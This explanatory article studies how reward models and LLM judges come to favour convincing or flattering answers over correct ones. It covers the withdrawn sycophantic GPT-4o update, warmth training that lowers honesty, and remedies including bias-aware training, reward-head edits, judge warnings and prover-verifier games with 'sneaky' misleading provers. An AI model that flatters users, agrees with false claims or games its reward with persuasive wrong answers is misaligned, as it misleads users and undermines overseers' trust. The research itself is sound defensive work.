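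Some results in the later study also count against warmth. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One version of the examples had warm replies throughout, and the other used a tone that suited the subject, such as direct for mathematics and firm for mistaken opinions. Accuracy on trivia and misconceptions changed little with either version. But on the test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pushed to spread disinformation, models trained on the warm version lost 15 points on average, while those trained on the varied version gained 2. The test has only 125 questions, so the result for any single model is rough, but all three models scored lower with the warm version than with the varied one.

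Shi and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to training on raters' scores. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, plus terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell, and the model became slightly more sycophantic. They call this result preliminary, and it comes from a single run with one small model. It is still the most relevant result here, because a tone that does little harm in examples may do more harm when a model can raise its score by exaggerating that tone.

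### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began rolling it back within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said that the update had added a reward based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on replies. OpenAI says that this feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

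An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above flattery, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score flattery 1.5 points above a correction. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user ratings 0.2, the correction leads by 0.5. If each has a weight of 0.5, flattery leads by 0.25. If b is 0.25 and the model starts out flattering 10% of the time, training on the first mixture lowers the rate to 1.5%, and training on the second raises it to 23%.

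Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the person who wrote the message, as Arena's votes do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings by someone else, but they haven't tested this.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the update. The results looked good in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users liked the update. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which had also been used as a reward in training, so it was likely to miss a fault in that feedback.

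The explanation comes only from the company, which called it an early assessment. The company published no comparison with an update that lacked the thumbs signal, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The case is therefore good evidence that approval and quality can diverge in a real product, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs signal contributed.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising that concerns about behaviour could block a release. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may reduce flattery that people tire of, but users can be satisfied with a chatbot for years and still hold false beliefs, such as that antibiotics cure colds.

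### A test to run during training

To catch this kind of failure before release, a developer can check at regular points during training how highly people rate the answers and how often the answers are correct. The test needs a fixed set of questions that have known answers and are not used in training. Some questions should include a user's mistaken belief or an emotional message, because those conditions widened the accuracy gap in the warmth study.

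At each checkpoint, the model answers every question. One group of people rates the answers under the usual protocol, without knowing which checkpoint they come from. Separately, the developer establishes which answers are correct, using either an answer key or experts who have sources and enough time, and records how many of the wrong answers the first group accepts. Here are the results of an invented run with 500 questions.

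| Checkpoint | Average rating (1–7) | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.6 | 68% | 41% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 72% | 40% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 73% | 44% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 69% | 58% |

Ratings and accuracy both rise until checkpoint 2 and then diverge. The developer would have released checkpoint 3 if they had relied only on the reward or the ratings.

A fall of 4 points could be due to chance, so the developer should compare answers to the same questions at both checkpoints. If 40 answers changed from correct to wrong and 20 from wrong to correct, the net loss is 20 in 500, or 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. That is enough to stop and investigate, although a second sample of answers from each checkpoint would make the result more reliable.

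Ratings that rise while accuracy stays level are harder to interpret, because the answers may simply have become clearer or kinder. If the last column shows that people accept more of the wrong answers, the model is probably becoming more convincing, since clearer writing should make errors easier to spot.

When the lines diverge, the developer should first check whether the model and the scorer both had the leaflet. If either lacked it, providing it may help more than changing the reward. Picking the same letter for nearly every multiple-choice question is another sign that the model can't find the answers. If neither problem turns up, going back to checkpoint 2 limits the damage, but the score will still reward persuasion when training restarts.

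## Correcting a score that rewards persuasion

A developer can correct the score by changing the training data, the reward model's internal calculations or the judge's instructions, or by training the chatbot to write answers that are easier to check. Many corrections make the score ignore a cue without making it follow evidence. With the invented weights from the first section (1.0 for correctness and 1.5 for convincing wording), setting the weight for convincing wording to zero would put the plain correct answer, at 1.0, above the invented medical review, at 0. But the leaflet answer would also score 1.0, so being checkable would still add nothing to its score. A correction can also go too far. If convincing wording had a weight of −1.5, the ward answer would score −0.5 and lose to the bare wrong answer. A kind reply to the exhausted father could lose in the same way.

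### Adding wrong answers that carry the cue

In the bias-aware training that Zhou and colleagues propose, GPT-4o writes extra wrong answers for ordinary preference pairs. Each extra answer looks plausible, contains a subtle error and displays a chosen cue, such as an emotional tone or a citation. The better answer stays as it was. The reward model then learns to score the better answer above all the others at once, by minimising

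loss = −log [exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + sum of exp(s′/τ) over the worse answers)]

Here s is the better answer's score, s′ is the score of a worse answer, and τ is a constant, set to 0.5. If the better answer scores 1.0 and the ordinary worse answer scores 0, the loss is 0.13. Adding a wrong answer that scores 1.5 because of its convincing wording raises the loss to 1.35, so training mostly pushes that answer's score down.

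LLM judges first learn to imitate a few hundred to about a thousand judgments written by GPT-4o, then go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. The table compares bias-aware training with ordinary training. Its last column averages scores on four public tests of general judging ability.

| Model | Training | BSR | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
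| Reward model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 73% |
| | Bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 73% |
| Reward model (Llama-3.1-8B) | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 72% |
| | Bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 72% |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 64% |
| | Bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 62% |

The extra answers account for most of the improvement. When the researchers added them to the Qwen reward model's data without changing the ordinary loss, its BSR fell to 14.4%. The averages don't show that all three models lost 3 to 4 points on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

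More of this data isn't necessarily better. The LLM judge in the table was trained on one pair with a cue for every four ordinary pairs. With equal numbers of each, its BSR was no lower (11.9%), and its accuracy on one general test fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

All three models were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate when the cue was present. A model that ignored the cue should have done about equally well with and without it, so these models may have learned to treat the cue as a sign of a wrong answer. Their training data would encourage this, since GPT-4o added cues only to wrong answers. The benchmark's Gemini filter may also have made the versions with cues easier.

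JudgeBiasBench can't show whether the models penalise an answer for its tone or citations, because it adds these cues only to the worse answer. If the models do penalise them, the leaflet answer would lose points for naming its source and the father would get a colder reply. The obvious safeguard is to add each cue to correct answers as often as to wrong ones, so that the cue doesn't predict whether an answer is correct.

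### Training on answers written with and without evidence

An earlier approach started from what makes an answer good instead of from a list of cues. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, wrote rules, which they call axioms, that say which of two answers should win. Three of the rules concern evidence:

- ChatGPT's answer based on relevant web pages should beat its answer from memory.
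- An answer based on relevant passages should beat one based on irrelevant passages.
- Both the answer from memory and the answer based on web pages should beat a corrupted version of the latter, in which a model has changed the facts but kept them believable.

Other pairs came from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, from answers to related but different questions, and from merging two popular answers into a more thorough one. The researchers asked people to compare the answers and dropped any type of pair in which people chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

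The corrupted answers are the most useful for teaching a model to follow evidence. Each is made from a web-based answer and should look much like it, so the model has to compare their claims. Without them, a model could learn to prefer web-based answers just because they contain citations and details. The preference model can also take passages of evidence as an extra input. For the antibiotics question, it could compare the leaflet's text with one answer saying that colds are not on the list and another saying that they are.

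The published rankings are a limited test of how well a model judges evidence. A small model trained on votes alone scored 31.2 for ranking Stack Exchange answers, with 100 meaning that it always put the best answer first. Also training on answers to related questions raised the score to 64.3, but adding the web-based and corrupted answers left it at about 65. The correct ranking in this test depends on users' votes, so a model would gain little by spotting false claims that voters had missed.

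Pairs with irrelevant evidence had a clearer effect. They raised the model's score for finding relevant passages in a search collection from 9.4 to 25.0, although the training passages came from the same collection. Rosset and colleagues also report that a preference model with only about 220 million parameters agreed with human labels more often than GPT-4 did. They didn't use it to train a chatbot, so the study can't show whether a chatbot would learn to give better evidence or just more citations.

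None of the rules mentions tone, so they give a model no direct reason to penalise kindness.

### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model takes new data and computing time, so some researchers edit the finished model instead. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, targeted length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. Using 500 examples, they measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the amount of each feature. They then fixed the activity of each neuron that followed a feature most closely at its median, so these neurons gave the same signal for every answer. The edit changed fewer than 2% of the neurons.

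In one of their examples, the question is why leaves change color in autumn. The wrong answer has bold type and several paragraphs, and it gives an invented "autumn hormone" as the cause. The reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer 0.016 above a short correct one before the edit and 0.063 below it afterwards. The ranking reversed, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the correct answer's chance of being preferred rose only from 49.6% to 51.6%.

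The overall gains were also small. The table shows accuracy on two parts of RM-Bench, a test of whether style misleads reward models. The worse answer has the more elaborate style in the "hard" part, and the better answer has it in the "easy" part. The length penalty subtracts points for every character.

| Reward model | Version | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | Original | 45.7% | 86.7% |
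| | Length penalty | 51.3% | 84.0% |
| | Neuron edit | 47.6% | 86.2% |
| FsfairX | Original | 49.8% | 88.4% |
| | Length penalty | 59.6% | 82.4% |
| | Neuron edit | 49.0% | 89.0% |

The neuron edit did less harm than the length penalty when the stylish answer was right, but it hardly helped when the stylish answer was wrong. Shinoda and colleagues then used the original and edited reward models to choose training pairs for two chatbots. On TruthfulQA, the edit raised the chatbots' scores by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of four cases and lowered them by 0.3 in the fourth. Changes this small could be due to chance. The method covers only format, so it does not correct any preference for a kind tone, assertiveness or emotion.

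Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, cover more cues, including confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji as well as length and formatting. They edit only the reward head, the last step of the reward model. Before this step, the model has turned the answer into a list of numbers, h. The head multiplies these by a list of weights, w, and adds the results to get the reward. To reduce the effect of confidence, for example, the method first finds the direction C in which h tends to change as answers become more confident. It then changes the weights:

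new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. If λ is 1, moving along C no longer changes the reward. A smaller λ leaves some of the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

Suppose h contains two numbers, one for correctness and one for confidence, and w is (1.0, 1.5). The plain correct answer has h = (1, 0) and the review answer has h = (0, 1), so the review answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.0. If C is (0, 1) and λ is 1, the new weights are (1.0, 0), and the correct answer scores higher, 1.0 to 0.

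The developer needn't know in advance which cue is distorting the rewards, as long as it is on the list. For each new set of answers, the method selects cues that the rewards follow closely and whose removal would change the rewards most. It doesn't need labels showing which answers are better. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models, with an existing retraining method for comparison.

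| Test | Original | Retrained | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena votes that conflict with style | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

In the Arena row, the original models disagreed with the voters about two thirds of the time. After the edit, they agreed with the voters about as often as chance, so the edit had removed much of the influence of style but left the average model with little ability to judge content.

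Liu and colleagues also trained two small chatbots with the original and edited versions of one of the reward models. With the original, the Qwen chatbot's average answer grew from 274 words to 331, but with the edited version it reached only 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the chatbots' sycophancy at 0.08 and 0.11 after training with the original, and at 0.04 and 0.03 with the edited version. It rated answer quality higher with the edited version for one chatbot and about the same for the other. The researchers don't report whether the answers became more accurate, or whether users missed the warmth.

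### When the cue carries information

This edit can also remove useful information. Suppose confident answers in the training data are more often correct, so C is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). With λ at 1, the new weights are (−0.08, 0.06). The review answer now scores higher, at 0.06 to −0.08, because the edit removed the preference for correctness along with the one for confidence.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested which of a reward model's preferences a simple edit can remove. They averaged the difference between the model's internal representations of answers with and without a cue, treated the result as the cue's direction, and removed the component along that direction from every answer's representation.

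The edit worked fairly well for hedging. Before the edit, all five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer beginning "I'm not entirely sure". When a correct answer began that way, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The edit reduced this penalty. It also led the models to prefer direct wording on questions they got right without any hedging, and hedged wording on questions they got wrong.

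How much of the component to remove depends on the model. In another test, the researchers added a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that label predicted whether the model had picked the right answer. For the Qwen version of Skywork-V2, removing the whole component raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama version, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, evidently because that version's preference for confidence contained information about correctness. Removing half of the component left the Llama version's correlation unchanged.

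To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The four newer models then favored the wrong suggestion 24% to 58% of the time. The edit couldn't reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. This fits the finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that raters also prefer agreement when the user's claim is valid. Such ratings tend to teach a reward model to reward agreement, and the model has to check the user's claim to avoid rewarding agreement with a wrong one.

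BiasReducer's lower sycophancy scores don't contradict this result, because Liu and colleagues didn't report whether the trained chatbots also agreed less with users who were right.

Fein and colleagues also found signs of overcorrection in the training data. Developers had curated the data for several newer reward models to remove a preference for long answers. Those models penalised length and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

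### Warning a judge before it decides

LLM judges can be given instructions, so the easiest remedy is to tell them about the cue. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared warning the judge before its verdict with asking it afterwards to check the verdict for bias and reconsider. In the authority test, only the wrong answers had citations, which were invented. In the confidence test, wrong answers were assertive and correct ones tentative. The sentiment test checked whether the judge preferred positive wording. Each test had 500 questions, and the table gives the share of correct verdicts.

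| Cue | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
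| | gpt-oss-120b | 86.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

The warning helped most with invented citations. Claude made 106 mistakes with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and introduced about 3 new ones (inferred by subtraction), while self-critique corrected 28. In its critique, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question. Self-critique also takes extra model calls, while a warning adds only a few sentences to the prompt.

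These results don't show that a warned judge follows evidence. Since only wrong answers had citations, a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The researchers also don't report how the judges did on the same questions without the cues, so citations may not have caused some of the mistakes under the standard prompt.

Lukassen and colleagues found that several 2026 judges already penalise invented citations heavily, even when the better answer contains them. Warning such a judge about authority could make it reject the leaflet answer more often. A warning about sentiment could also count against the kind reply to the father, although a developer can leave that warning out when the user wants comfort.

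### Rewarding a judge for sound reasons

A judge might choose the leaflet answer over the review answer only because it is shorter. Training that rewards correct verdicts would reinforce that reason. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore score the judge's written reasons as well, with a method called DeCert. They collect eight judgments of each pair of answers from two language models and score each judgment on three qualities:

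- *Soundness* is whether the judge's claims are supported by the evidence it cites and its conclusions follow. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim behind it.
- *Coverage* is whether the judge deals with the differences that matter. Another language model lists these without seeing the judgment.
- *Decision support* is whether the claims that pass the check are enough to justify the verdict.

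The method multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. If a judge accurately notes that the leaflet answer is shorter and says nothing else, it might score 0.9 for soundness, 0.1 for coverage and 0.3 for decision support. The result is 0.30, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.43. The low scores therefore count for more. The method then combines this quality score, Q, with the verdict:

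Total = (O + λQ) / (1 + λ)

O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is between 0 and 1, so a correct verdict always ranks above a wrong one. If all eight verdicts are correct, the judgments with the best and worst reasons can still form a training pair, provided their scores differ enough. Training on verdicts alone would not use that difference.

The researchers compared DeCert with training on verdicts alone, using the same source of data. On RM-Bench, a Llama judge was 67.0% accurate with DeCert and 63.3% with verdicts alone, while a Qwen judge was 76.2% accurate with DeCert and 73.5% with verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, where a judge had to be right in both answer orders, the Llama judge scored 42.6% with DeCert and 39.1% with verdicts alone, and the Qwen judge scored 52.0% and 48.3%.

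In a separate test of whether the judge's reasons followed the evidence, the researchers changed an important point in one of the two answers and checked whether the reasons changed too. In the antibiotics example, the edit might make the leaflet answer misstate what antibiotics act on. DeCert raised the share of reasons that adapted to the edit from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. It also reduced how often the Llama judge repeated a claim that was no longer true, from 34.0% to 11.1% of cases.

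But the judge's only evidence here is the question and the two answers. A judge could accurately write that the review answer cites a study of 4,200 patients, and the soundness check wouldn't reveal that the study doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that the written reasons reflect how the judge decides. This matters because Huo and colleagues' speech judges rarely mentioned the features that had changed their verdicts.

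DeCert's criteria may undervalue tone, although DeCert doesn't penalise it directly. For general questions, correctness and following instructions each have a weight of 30%, completeness 25% and clarity 15%. Kindness to the father would count only if the judge treated it as part of what he had asked for.

### Training answers to be checkable

The other remedies change how a model scores answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, also trained the model that writes them. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and two language models, a "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that judges them. Training repeats three steps:

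1. The verifier learns from labelled solutions to predict which ones are correct.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, so the verifier learns to catch the latest tricks.

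If a sneaky solution scores well because it sounds certain, training should lead the next verifier to give certainty less weight. The helpful prover then has to earn its score in some other way, such as by writing out steps that a weak model can follow. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the reward didn't change as the model's wrong answers became more convincing.

During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training hadn't used their judgments. They became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

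A prover trained only to reach the right answer solved more problems than one also trained to make its solutions easy to check, but people found its solutions harder to check. A developer might accept lower accuracy in exchange for easier checking when the output is an explanation for a patient, who has to decide whether to believe it, but not when it is a calculation that a program can check.

This method comes closer to making the score follow evidence than removing a named cue does, because the verifier has to learn what distinguishes correct solutions from convincing wrong ones. Kind answers can still score well, provided that sneaky answers don't use kindness so often that the verifier learns to distrust it. However, the method needs many questions with known answers, and an answer about antibiotics, unlike a mathematical solution, doesn't contain most of what a reader needs to check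 it. If the verifier can't read the leaflet, the prover can only learn to write answers that look checkable.
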